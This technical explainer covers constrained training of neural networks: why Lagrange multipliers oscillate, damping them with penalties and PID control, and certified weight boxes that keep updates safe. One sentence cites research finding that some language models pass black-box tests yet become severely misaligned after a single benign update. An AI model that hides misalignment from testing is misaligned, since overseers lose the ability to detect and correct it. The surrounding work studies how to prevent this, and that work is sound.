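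Deng and colleagues test the method by training linear models and neural networks on synthetic data, rainfall data and credit records. On one rainfall task, it took 15 seconds and had a test error of 7.3 per cent, while projecting at every step took 659 seconds and had a test error of 7.1 per cent. Across all the tasks, the method was between 7 and 207 times faster, although the two methods made different numbers of updates on some tasks. Deng and colleagues name the alignment of language models as an application but do not test the method on a language model.

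## Theory: why Lagrange multipliers oscillate

Projection requires the nearest feasible point, which nobody can compute for a limit on behaviour. The multiplier method requires only the size of the current violation and the direction in which the weights should move to reduce it. It also uses very little memory. Each limit needs one four-byte multiplier, and the computer can add the loss and all the constraints, each weighted by its multiplier, before it calculates a gradient. It therefore stores one gradient, whereas projection stores a separate gradient for every limit. The method oscillates because of how the weights and the multipliers move together.

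### Descent on the weights, ascent on the multiplier

For a limit $g(\theta) \le 0$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = f(\theta) + \lambda\, g(\theta), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Gradient descent-ascent changes the weights to lower this function and changes the multiplier to raise it:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta_\lambda\, g(\theta_t)\big), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big[\nabla f(\theta_t) + \lambda_{t+1} \nabla g(\theta_t)\big].$$

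The derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $g$, so the multiplier is a running total of past violations, scaled by $\eta_\lambda$ and never allowed below zero. For an equality constraint, $g(\theta) = 0$, $\lambda$ can take either sign. The updates above are alternating because the weight update uses the new multiplier, whereas a simultaneous update would use the old one. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, prefer alternating updates, which are more stable and take no extra computation.

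Training has to update the multiplier by gradient ascent on $\mathcal{L}$. If it minimized $\mathcal{L}$ over both variables, it could lower $\mathcal{L}$ without bound at any point that violates the equality by sending $\lambda$ to plus or minus infinity.

The method overshoots because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. It rises for as long as the weights violate the limit, so it peaks just as they first satisfy the limit. The weights then keep moving into the feasible set and lose performance unnecessarily. The multiplier falls while there is slack, but by the time it is low enough, the weights are already moving back out. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes this in terms of control engineering. Plain ascent is integral control, which reacts only to accumulated error, and a badly tuned integral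 controller typically has a quarter-cycle lag between the violation and the multiplier.

### A spring with friction

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, made this precise in the late 1980s. They let the steps become infinitely small, so that the updates turn into differential equations. With dots for rates of change and $a$ for the speed of the multiplier relative to the weights, an equality constraint gives

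$$\dot\theta = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot\lambda = a\, g(\theta).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second removes $\dot\lambda$:

$$\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + a\, g\, \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The last term pulls the weights towards the surface $g = 0$ with a force that grows with the violation. The middle term is friction, and its strength is the curvature of the Lagrangian. The total energy $\tfrac12\|\dot\theta\|^2 + \tfrac{a}{2} g^2$ changes at the rate $-\dot\theta^\top A\, \dot\theta$. If $A$ is positive definite (the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction), any movement loses energy. If the weights and multipliers also stay bounded, the system comes to rest on the constraint.

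One weight is enough to see the behaviour. Minimize $\tfrac12 x^2$ subject to $x = 1$. Then $\dot x = -x - \lambda$ and $\dot\lambda = a(x-1)$, so

$$\ddot x + \dot x + a x = a.$$

The distance from $x = 1$ decays like $e^{rt}$, where $r^2 + r + a = 0$, so $r = \tfrac12(-1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4a})$. If $a$ is at most 1/4, both roots are real and $x$ settles without oscillating, but if $a$ exceeds 1/4, the roots are complex and $x$ oscillates.

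Starting from $x = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$, the weight overshoots to 1.16 at $a = 1$. At $a = 25$ it overshoots to 1.73 and then falls back to 0.47. The swings decay like $e^{-t/2}$ in both cases, because the friction comes from the loss and does not depend on the multiplier's speed. A faster multiplier therefore produces larger and quicker swings that last just as long. With a slow multiplier, at $a = 0.1$, there are no swings, but the violation shrinks only like $e^{-0.11t}$.

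Finite steps make the oscillation worse. With simultaneous updates and a weight step size of $\eta$, each step multiplies the oscillation's squared amplitude by $1 - \eta + a\eta^2$. The oscillation dies out only if $a\eta$, the multiplier's step size, is below 1.

### When the friction disappears

Now replace $\tfrac12 x^2$ by the linear objective $x$, again subject to $x = 1$. A linear function has no curvature, so $A = 0$ and, at $a = 1$,

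$$\ddot x = -(x - 1).$$

The weight swings around 1 for ever. In discrete time it does not even keep to a fixed range. Write $p = x - 1$ for the violation and $q = \lambda + 1$ for the multiplier's distance from its correct value of $-1$. Simultaneous updates with step $h$ give

$$p_{t+1} = p_t - h q_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + h p_t, \qquad p_{t+1}^2 + q_{t+1}^2 = (1 + h^2)(p_t^2 + q_t^2).$$

The distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + h^2}$ at every step. At $h = 0.1$ the growth is only half a per cent per step, but after 1,000 steps the distance is about 145 times larger. At $h = 0.01$, covering the same time takes 10,000 steps, and the distance still grows by 65 per cent. Alternating updates stop the growth in this example, but the iterates then circle the solution in a steady cycle and never reach it.

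Platt and Barr encountered the undamped case in practice when they tried to use the multiplier method to make a small network recover a permutation matrix (a grid of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and column) from a noisy signal. The task has a linear objective and nonlinear constraints, and the method oscillated without settling.

A language model's loss is not linear, but only its curvature along the direction in which a constraint pushes damps the oscillation. The loss is nearly flat in most directions, so it probably provides little damping for many constraints on large models, though a developer would have to measure this for each constraint to be sure.

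### What a nonconvex network adds

In a deep network the friction can also be negative. The problem that defeated every fixed penalty, minimizing $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, shows how. At the solution $x = \arcsin\epsilon$, the correct multiplier is $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, and the second derivative of the Lagrangian is

$$-\cos x - \lambda \sin x = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \epsilon^2}}.$$

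This is about $-1.15$ at $\epsilon = 0.5$. The solution is a local maximum of the Lagrangian in $x$, so it is not a min-max point, and descent on the weights leads away from it. The friction term in the equation of motion speeds the weight up instead of slowing it down. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, stress that such optima are valid solutions of the constrained problem, but plain descent-ascent cannot reach them, however small its steps.

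The multiplier also has no effect on the weights where the constraint's gradient is zero. For example, the two-weight network that outputs $w_1 w_2 x$ violates its limit at $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, where the gradient is zero. The multiplier rises at every step, but its product with the gradient stays zero.

A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid these difficulties for min-max problems in general. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies functions that need not be convex in the minimizing variables or concave in the maximizing ones, with coupled constraints, where the choices open to one side depend on what the other has chosen. In this setting, a min-max point may not exist, and deciding whether even an approximate one exists is NP-hard.

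An approximate *local* min-max point, where neither side can gain much from a small move, always exists if the allowed moves are small enough. Finding one is PPAD-complete, as is computing a Nash equilibrium. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but no fast algorithm is known for the hardest of them, which include these two. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove, without relying on unproven assumptions, that an algorithm which can only query the function and its gradient may need exponentially many queries in the number of variables. Ordinary minimization to accuracy $\epsilon$ needs a number of queries proportional to $1/\epsilon$, regardless of the number of variables.

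Later work removed the coupling. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove PPAD-hardness when every variable simply lies between 0 and 1. They connect the result to cycling, because general descent-ascent has no measure of progress like the loss, which always falls in ordinary descent. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that, even with one variable on each side, any deterministic algorithm with query access needs on the order of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ queries.

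None of this proves that training with multipliers is intractable. A Lagrangian is much more restricted than the functions in these theorems, because it is linear in $\lambda$ and the permitted values of $\lambda$ do not depend on the weights. Bernasconi and Castiglioni note that many algorithms converge at polynomial rates when the function is concave in the maximizing variables, which includes the linear case. The nearest hardness result, in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), covers functions quadratic in one set of variables and linear in the other, but its proof requires coupling between the permitted values of the two sets, which a Lagrangian lacks.

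The polynomial rates, however, concern points where the gradients nearly vanish. If an algorithm caps the multiplier to keep the problem bounded, such a point can still violate the limit, as the two-weight network does at zero. So the hardness theorems are a reason not to expect a general fix for unstable min-max training, and the small examples above are better evidence about multipliers.

### Adding friction with a penalty

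The oldest remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty and keeps the multiplier. For an equality,

$$\mathcal{L}_c = f + \lambda g + \tfrac{c}{2} g^2, \qquad A_c = A + c\,\nabla g \nabla g^\top + c\, g\, \nabla^2 g.$$

The middle term of $A_c$ acts as friction in exactly the direction that the constraint controls. In the quadratic example, it raises the friction from 1 to $1 + c$, so oscillation starts only when $a$ exceeds $(1+c)^2/4$. At the multiplier speed of 25 that sent the weight to 1.73, a penalty with $c = 9$ removes the oscillation. From the same start, the weight passes 1 only once, peaks at about 1.08 and then settles. With the linear objective, the friction rises from 0 to $c$. Platt and Barr fixed their permutation problem this way, and any $c$ between 0.02 and 2 was enough.

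The penalty also lets descent-ascent reach optima that it otherwise could not. In the cosine problem, the penalty adds curvature $c(1 - \epsilon^2)$ at the solution, which outweighs the negative curvature once $c > (1-\epsilon^2)^{-3/2}$. That threshold is 1.5 at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 12 at $\epsilon = 0.9$. Because it depends on the curvature at the solution, a developer does not know it in advance.

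The augmented Lagrangian can satisfy the constraint with a finite $c$, because the multiplier supplies the force needed at $g = 0$, where the penalty's force vanishes. A penalty alone would need an infinite $c$. In the quadratic example, a penalty with $c = 9$ leaves $x$ at 0.9. The classical method of multipliers minimizes $\mathcal{L}_c$ completely, adds $cg$ to the multiplier and repeats, which reduces the violation tenfold each round, from 0.1 after the first to 0.01 after the second and 0.001 after the third. In deep learning, one gradient step usually replaces the full minimization, so this tenfold reduction is no longer guaranteed.

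For an inequality constraint, the weight update replaces $\lambda$ with $\max(0, \lambda + c\,g)$, an estimate of the multiplier's next value. This term is zero when the constraint has enough slack, so the constraint then stops affecting the weights.

Too large a penalty again forces smaller steps, and it also slows convergence. In the quadratic example, with the multiplier's speed still at 25, the violation shrinks like $e^{-0.25t}$ at $c = 99$, compared with roughly $e^{-5t}$ at $c = 9$.

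### Adding friction through the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues get the same friction without touching the loss. They make the multiplier respond to the change in the violation as well as to its accumulated value:

$$\dot\lambda = a\, g + b\, \dot g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ddot\theta + (A + b\,\nabla g \nabla g^\top)\,\dot\theta + a\, g\,\nabla g = 0.$$

In the quadratic example the friction is $1 + b$, just as it was $1 + c$ with the penalty. Away from the constraint the two methods differ, because the penalty also adds $c\,g\,\nabla^2 g$, which can be negative.

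In discrete form this is a PID controller, the standard device for keeping a temperature or a speed at its target. It sets the multiplier to a weighted sum of the current violation (the proportional term), the accumulated violations (integral) and the latest increase in the violation (derivative), and never lets it fall below zero. The proportional term damps the oscillation. The integral term is still needed because only it can hold the multiplier at the right value when the violation is zero.

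The derivative term is harder to judge. Used alone with strength $\gamma$, it changes the example to $(1 + \gamma)\ddot x + \dot x + a(x - 1) = 0$. This adds mass rather than friction, so oscillation starts at a lower value of $a$, $1/(4(1+\gamma))$. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability. Their algorithm applies it only while the cost is rising, when it can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit.

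Sohrabi and colleagues add a filter for noise. Their controller, νPI, keeps a running average $\xi$ of the violation $e$ and updates

$$\xi_t = \nu\, \xi_{t-1} + (1-\nu)\, e_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \kappa_i\, e_t + \kappa_p\,(\xi_t - \xi_{t-1}).$$

Suppose $\nu = 0$, $\kappa_i = 1$ and $\kappa_p = 5$, and the violation falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Plain ascent would raise the multiplier by another 0.06. The controller changes it by $0.06 - 5 \times 0.04 = -0.14$, so the multiplier falls before the weights reach the boundary. If the violation instead rises from 0.06 to 0.10, the controller adds 0.30, whereas plain ascent would add 0.10.

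### Why momentum does not help

Although momentum works well on the weights, applying it to the multiplier makes the multiplier lag even further behind the violation. Momentum replaces the latest violation with a decaying sum of past ones, so the multiplier keeps rising after the weights have satisfied the limit.

Sohrabi and colleagues prove that ordinary momentum with step size $\alpha$ and decay $\beta$ is a special case of νPI, with $\nu = \beta$ and

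$$\kappa_i = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}, \qquad \kappa_p = -\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

At the usual $\beta = 0.9$, momentum has an integral gain of $10\alpha$ and a proportional gain of $-90\alpha$. The proportional gain should provide damping, but here it is large and negative. With Nesterov momentum it is $-81\alpha$.

A negative $\beta$ gives a positive proportional gain, and researchers have used it to reduce oscillation in other min-max problems. But the formulas imply $\kappa_p/\kappa_i = -\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is at most 1/2 for $\beta$ between $-1$ and 0. In the quadratic example with $a = 25$ and weight steps of 0.01, $\kappa_i$ is 0.25, so negative momentum can supply a proportional gain of at most 0.125, while removing the oscillation takes about 9.

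Momentum on the weights, which nearly every large run uses, adds another delay because the weights respond to an average over past values of the multiplier. If that average spans a time $\tau$, the example becomes $\tau\dddot x + \ddot x + \dot x + a(x-1) = 0$, and its oscillations grow when $a\tau > 1$. With a decay of 0.9, the average spans about ten steps, so the multiplier's step size has to stay below roughly 0.1 instead of 1.

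### Optimistic ascent and the augmented Lagrangian

Optimistic methods come from game theory, where each player adjusts its move on the assumption that the latest change will continue. Applied to the multiplier alone, optimistic ascent is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta_\lambda\, g_t + \omega\,(g_t - g_{t-1})\big),$$

where $g_t$ stands for $g(\theta_t)$. This is νPI without the filter, with $\kappa_i = \eta_\lambda$ and $\kappa_p = \omega$. It worked well in experiments but had no convergence guarantee until Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien showed that, for equalities, it is the augmented Lagrangian method under another name.

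The core of the argument takes two lines. Let $m_t$ be the multiplier of the augmented method, which grows by $\eta_\lambda g_t$ at each step. The weights respond to $M_t = m_t + c\,g_t$, and

$$M_t - M_{t-1} = \eta_\lambda\, g_t + c\,(g_t - g_{t-1}).$$

That is the optimistic update when $c = \omega$. If the two methods start from matching values and the coefficient stays constant, the weights receive the same gradients at every step and follow the same path. This holds for both plain gradient descent and Adam because the optimizer uses only the gradients. The same reasoning should apply to Muon.

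With inequality constraints, the two methods follow different paths because the augmented method clips at zero twice per step and the optimistic one only once. A local result still holds. Suppose a strict local solution satisfies the usual regularity conditions: the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent, each active constraint has a strictly positive multiplier, and the Lagrangian curves upwards along the directions that the constraints leave open. Then, for a large enough $\omega$ and small enough step sizes, optimistic ascent converges to that solution from nearby, and the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. Among points that meet the conditions on the gradients and multipliers, the method is stable only at such solutions.

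Having to start near the solution is a real restriction for a network that starts from random weights. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien derive a global guarantee only for convex problems with linear equalities. The size of $\omega$ that is sufficient again depends on the unknown solution, and excessive values make the problem badly conditioned. To set $\omega$, they suggest borrowing augmented Lagrangian schedules, which raise the coefficient when violations stop shrinking.

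The equivalence also requires exactly one weight step for each multiplier update. It fails if a developer measures safety only every hundred steps to save time. After the first step, the weights descend on the plain Lagrangian with a frozen multiplier, and in the cosine problem this moves them away from the solution. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian when there are several weight steps per multiplier update, but it needs the constraint's value and gradient at every step, so the developer no longer saves time on measurement.

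### What goes wrong at scale

A thousand multipliers take only four kilobytes, and the extra computation is modest. In two small experiments, Ramirez and colleagues measured running times 5.2 and 1.6 per cent longer than training under a fixed penalty. However, that baseline already includes evaluating the constraint. A constraint measured on safety data requires extra passes through the model on that data under either method, and a tenth as many safety tokens as training tokens means about a tenth more work.

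Noise is a more serious problem. Suppose a model may comply with at most 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and each training step tests 100 of them. At a true rate of 5 per cent, the measured rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and reducing that to half a point takes 1,900 requests per step. The integral term averages such errors over time, but the proportional term multiplies each one by $\kappa_p$ and passes it straight to the weights. The νPI filter with $\nu = 0.99$ cuts independent noise about 14-fold but adds a delay of about a hundred steps, and delay causes oscillation.

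The problem is worse when violations are rare. The dual restart, a known trick against overshoot, resets the multiplier to zero as soon as the weights satisfy the limit. If the limit is 0.1 per cent and the true rate is 0.2 per cent, 82 per cent of batches of 100 contain no violation, and each of them would reset the multiplier even though the true rate exceeds the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues cite noise as one reason restarts do not suit constrained problems in general.

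A single multiplier speed $a$ is hard to tune for several constraints. Take two linear constraints whose gradients have length 1 and an inner product of 0.98, so they point in nearly the same direction, and keep the loss curvature at 1. The spring is then 99 times stiffer for violations the two constraints share than for the difference between their violations. To avoid oscillation in the stiff direction, $a$ has to stay below about 0.126, and at that speed the error in the other direction shrinks only like $e^{-0.0025t}$. Adding friction along each constraint gradient does not remove the imbalance, because that friction is also 99 times stronger in the stiff direction.

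Limits can also contradict each other. Platt and Barr give the example of requiring both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. With the loss $\tfrac12 x^2$, the weight settles at 1/2 while one multiplier goes to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity. Ramirez and colleagues treat a multiplier that never stops growing as a useful sign that the limit cannot be satisfied. The sign is not conclusive, because the multiplier also keeps growing in the two-weight network stuck at zero, even though many other weights would satisfy that network's limit.

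The right values for all of these settings depend on the scale of the loss. If someone multiplies the loss by ten, the correct multipliers also rise tenfold, and Stooke and colleagues point out that every gain must be adjusted to preserve the dynamics. They reduce this sensitivity by rescaling the constraint's gradient to the length of the loss gradient, which requires computing the two separately. A developer can try twenty combinations of gains overnight on a small network, but each trial on a trillion-weight model may take weeks on thousands of processors. Good gains from a smaller model may not transfer, because friction and stiffness depend on the curvature and gradients of the particular network.

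A bad setting may also go unnoticed until late in training. With little damping, one oscillation of plain descent-ascent takes about $2\pi/(\sqrt{\eta\,\eta_\lambda}\,\|\nabla g\|)$ steps. That is about 6,300 steps for a weight step size $\eta$ of 0.0001, a multiplier step size $\eta_\lambda$ of 0.01 and a constraint gradient of length 1. A run of 10,000 steps then covers only about one and a half cycles, so whether its final weights satisfy the limit depends largely on where in the cycle it stops.

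Even a well-damped run can violate the limit at any step. Sohrabi and colleagues state that Lagrangian approaches are not in general feasible methods, and they judge success by the violation at the end of training. In fine-tuning, the model usually starts within the limit, so the multiplier starts at zero, and plain ascent leaves it there until the model has broken the limit. A proportional or derivative term can react earlier, while the value is rising but still permitted, and a developer can leave a margin by setting the target below the real limit. Neither measure guarantees that every step stays within the limit. If only the final weights matter, the developer can test saved copies and release one that passes, but this doesn't help if the model acts on real systems during training.

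## Proofs that an update is safe, and how far they reach

Projection onto a linearized limit lets small errors through, and multipliers adjust only after a violation. Testing the model after each update catches some failures but reveals little about the next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that some language models pass every standard black-box test, which checks only outputs, and become severely misaligned after a single benign update. To guarantee in advance that an update is safe, a developer needs a proof that covers weights training has not reached yet.

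Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues base such a proof on a locally invariant domain. This is a connected region $T$ of weight space that contains the current weights and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

As before, $\phi$ is a score that should stay low and $\delta$ is the threshold. The average runs over inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ from the old task. The definition does not depend on the new data, the new loss or the optimizer, so any update that ends inside $T$ meets the limit, even if an adversary chose the training data. It does not guarantee success on the new task, which nobody can promise for data they have not seen. Enlarging the region can improve the best result available inside it but cannot worsen it, so the method looks for the largest region it can certify.

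### Bounding a network over a box of weights

To make the search possible, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mainly use boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. They then need to know the worst output that any weights in the box can produce for a given input. Interval bound propagation gives a safe estimate of this in one pass through the network. It replaces every number with an interval, which one can write as a centre plus or minus a radius. Adding two intervals adds their radii, and multiplying them follows the rule

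$$(a \pm r)(b \pm s) \subseteq ab \pm (|a|s + |b|r + rs).$$

Many activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between layers, never decrease as their input grows. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is one example. The computer only has to apply such a function to both ends of the input interval to get the output interval. The whole pass takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary one.

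Take a network with three weights. It multiplies an input of 1 by $w = 2$ and applies ReLU, which gives a hidden value $h = 2$. The second layer multiplies $h$ by $v_1 = 2$ and $v_2 = 1$, which gives scores of 4 and 2. The first score belongs to the correct answer, so the network is right as long as that score is higher. If every weight may move by up to 0.1, the intervals are

$$h = 2 \pm 0.1, \qquad v_1 h = 4 \pm 0.41, \qquad v_2 h = 2 \pm 0.31.$$

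One more layer increases the radius from 0.1 to as much as 0.41. The first score is still at least 3.59 and the second at most 2.31, which proves that every network in the box answers correctly.

With a radius of 0.3, the intervals become $4 \pm 1.29$ and $2 \pm 0.99$, which overlap, so the proof fails. But the answer is correct everywhere in the box, because $v_1$ is at least 1.7 and $v_2$ is at most 1.3. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest $h$ in one score with the largest $h$ in the other, although both scores use the same $h$. Interval propagation can certify a radius of at most 0.27, while the true limit is 0.5.

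This error compounds with depth. Suppose a layer with fixed weights rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees, turning $(a, b)$ into $\big((a-b)/\sqrt2,\ (a+b)/\sqrt2\big)$. Each output interval is then $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the input intervals. After eight such layers, every pair is back at its starting point, but the intervals are 16 times as wide. The intervals grow faster in layers with more values. For a typical rotation of 4,096 values, the factor is about 51 per layer, or more than 130,000 after three layers. Real networks differ from stacks of rotations, and their activation functions cut some intervals short, but these networks also contain many weights of opposite sign whose effects cancel in practice and add up in the bound.

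### From bounds to a certificate

For each test example, the method gives the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. If the correct class still wins, every setting of the weights in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of such examples is a lower bound on test accuracy for any weights in the box.

The search then enlarges the box by gradient steps, with a Lagrange multiplier on the limit. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The instability of gradient descent-ascent does less harm here than in ordinary training, because the computer certifies the finished box using real accuracy. A badly tuned search gives a small box or one that fails the check, but not a false certificate.

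In the three-weight network, the largest box by volume that passes lets $w$ move by 0.19 and the two later weights by 0.32 each. The weight $w$ gets less room because both later weights magnify its interval, even though any positive value of $w$ would give the same answer. The largest box is not always the most useful. In one search of 1,000 iterations, the boxes that allowed the best learning of the next task appeared early. Later iterations seemed to add room mostly for weights that hardly affect the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes from the search and choose among them during later training.

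A developer has only $N$ examples, while the definition averages over every input of the relevant kind. If $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality closes this gap. With probability at least $1 - \beta$, the limit holds for the full distribution if the worst-case average on the sample is at most

$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\beta = 0.01$, the correction is 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough for a limit of 10 per cent on classification errors. For a limit of 0.1 per cent on harmful answers, the developer needs more than 2.3 million examples just to bring the correction below the limit. If no example can fail anywhere in the box, an exact binomial bound can establish the same limit with only about 4,600.

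The examples must be drawn independently from the distribution the model will face, so the guarantee does not cover a user who deliberately searches for unusual prompts. They must also be independent of the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data, but their published algorithm uses the same dataset for training and for the box search. A strict certificate would need a fresh sample drawn after the search.

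Enforcing the finished box takes very little computation, because the computer only clamps each weight to its interval after each update. With several old tasks, the weights must stay in the overlap of the tasks' boxes, which is itself a box.

### What the experiments certified

In the Split-MNIST experiment, a network learns the ten handwritten digits as five tasks of two digits each. The network has two convolutional layers with eight channels each and one dense layer, with fewer than 100,000 weights, and the results are averages over 100 runs. When the network was told which pair of digits an image came from, every continual-learning method retained the old tasks while learning new ones. When it had to choose among all the digits learned so far, every method lost accuracy as tasks accumulated. Training inside the box was competitive with methods that offer no guarantee.

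However, the box can leave little room for learning. In a two-task version of the hardest setting, accuracy on the second task was 20 per cent with the plain box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used a sample of second-task data to choose 82.5 per cent of the weights to freeze, and searched for a box over the rest. This raised the accuracy to 73 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the best setting without such a sample. The guarantee for the first task holds whatever data come later, but learning the second task well depended on having a sample of its data in advance.

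Training on two tasks took 43 seconds with the certificate and 16 without it. The box search accounted for 13 of the 27 extra seconds, slightly less than half, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to it.

For Split-CIFAR10, they trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on the first task and then fine-tuned only its final linear layer. With ten classes, that layer has 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. An appendix instead describes a small multi-layer classifier on top of the ResNet. In the version where each task is to decide whether a picture shows an animal, their method was consistently more accurate than the others, but its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the others achieved in practice.

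The language-model experiments certify even less of the network. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and a linear layer trained on that vector decides whether the text is hate speech. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze five embedding models, certified a box for the linear layer on one dataset and then updated the layer on five others. They did the same for sentiment analysis, going from English reviews to other languages. The certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the original task, sometimes with slightly worse performance on the new one. With OpenAI's embedding, which has 3,072 entries, a two-class classifier has about 6,000 weights. For a single linear layer with fixed inputs, interval propagation finds the exact worst case for each example, because no uncertain hidden value feeds several scores. These results show that one can protect a classifier attached to a language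 model, but not whether one can protect the language model itself.

The statistical correction is unnecessary when a developer can list every relevant input. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning in small grid worlds, where an agent must avoid holes in the ice or poisoned apples. The method lists every position where some action is dangerous and certifies a box in which the agent's top-ranked action is safe at all of them. If a position has $M$ safe actions, proving that their combined probability exceeds $M/(M+1)$ is enough, because no single unsafe action can then outrank all the safe ones.

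On a four-by-four frozen lake, ordinary fine-tuning for a new layout left 10 per cent of episodes on the old layout safe. A well-known soft penalty on changes to important weights left 60 per cent safe, and the box kept all of them safe. All three methods learned the new layout perfectly. The guarantee requires the agent always to take its top-ranked action, but language models usually choose their next token at random from several likely ones. Another obstacle to applying the guarantee to language models is that nobody can list every possible prompt.

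### The earlier method of shrinking boxes

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start from the current weights and grow a box around them. InterContiNet, an earlier algorithm from Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, starts with the largest interval still available for each weight and shrinks it. It first trains the centres of the intervals on the ordinary loss, using a squashing function to keep each centre inside the previous task's interval. It then shrinks the radii until the certified accuracy exceeds a chosen share of the actual accuracy. Each task's box lies inside the previous one, so every earlier certificate stays valid.

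In one run on pictures of clothing, accuracy on the first task was 95.3 per cent. With the share set at 95 per cent, later training could not reduce it below 90.5 per cent. With the share set at 5 per cent, the certificate guaranteed almost nothing, but first-task accuracy stayed above 90 per cent throughout. The certificate gives a bound for the worst network in the box, and ordinary training may never produce one nearly as bad.

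On the hardest version of Split-MNIST, InterContiNet averaged 40.7 per cent accuracy over the five tasks, against 49.4 per cent for the best method without a guarantee and 98.5 per cent for training on all the digits at once. Its guarantee covers only the training examples. It also excludes batch normalization, a common component that rescales values using running averages, because later training can change those averages unpredictably.

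Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed in their tests, leaving no room to learn. They also report that InterContiNet took 70 seconds, compared with 43 for their own method. Wołczyk and colleagues found that their InterContiNet network could still learn after 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so the collapse may depend heavily on tuning.

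### Whether the proofs extend to large models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that their framework can accommodate arbitrarily large foundation models. In one sense it can, because the procedure is sound at any size, never certifying a box without a valid bound, and the computation is manageable. Their language-model experiments used 700 search iterations of 1,024 examples each, which would come to about 0.7 billion tokens if each example were a 1,000-token text. Even if each token took several times the usual computation, the total would be tiny compared with training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The two limits per weight take twice as much memory as the model itself when stored at the same precision as the weights.

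But a sound box may be too small to use. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and that in deep enough networks the early layers may become effectively frozen while the last layers can still change somewhat. The method then resembles freezing most of the model and training its final layer, which is how they set up their larger experiments. Anisimov and colleagues expect their bounds to be similarly conservative in larger networks, and mention tighter bounding methods such as CROWN, which take more computation.

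Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, add further difficulties. Attention multiplies two uncertain quantities, so their radii compound. Many language models also use activation functions that dip slightly before they rise, so bounding their output takes a more careful rule than applying the function to both ends of the interval. Better bounds may reduce these technical obstacles, but neither group has certified updates throughout a language model.

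### Boxes that protect a file

Models with billions of weights have stayed within hard boxes, though for a different purpose. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, start from a model that a developer has released in 4-bit form. The file stores a code from 0 to 15 for each weight and a scale for each block of, typically, 64 weights. The code picks one of 16 levels, which the scale then multiplies. In the common NF4 format, the levels on either side of 0.161 are 0.080 and 0.246. In a block with a scale of 1, any value between about 0.120 and 0.204 therefore rounds to 0.161. This interval is the weight's cell, and the method stores new knowledge only by moving weights within their cells:

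$$W = \hat W + M \odot \tanh(s\,BA^\top).$$

Here $\hat W$ holds the stored values, and $M$ holds each value's distance to the nearer edge of its cell, minus a small margin. $A$ and $B$ are thin trainable matrices, $s$ is a fixed number, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push a weight out of its cell. Rounding the updated weights with the original scales therefore returns exactly the original codes.

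Liu and colleagues checked whether every constrained weight in their runs stayed in its cell, including 24 billion in a 27-billion-weight model. The only failures they report in completed runs were two sequences of six updates in which one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell. In a test on an 8-billion-weight model, 37,443 weights landed outside their cells when rounded to 16 bits for storage, and none did in 32 bits. Freezing the 272,192 weights with the narrowest cells, about 4 in 100,000, solved the problem at 16 bits. The same rounding could move a weight just outside a box certified for behaviour, so any such certificate needs a margin too.

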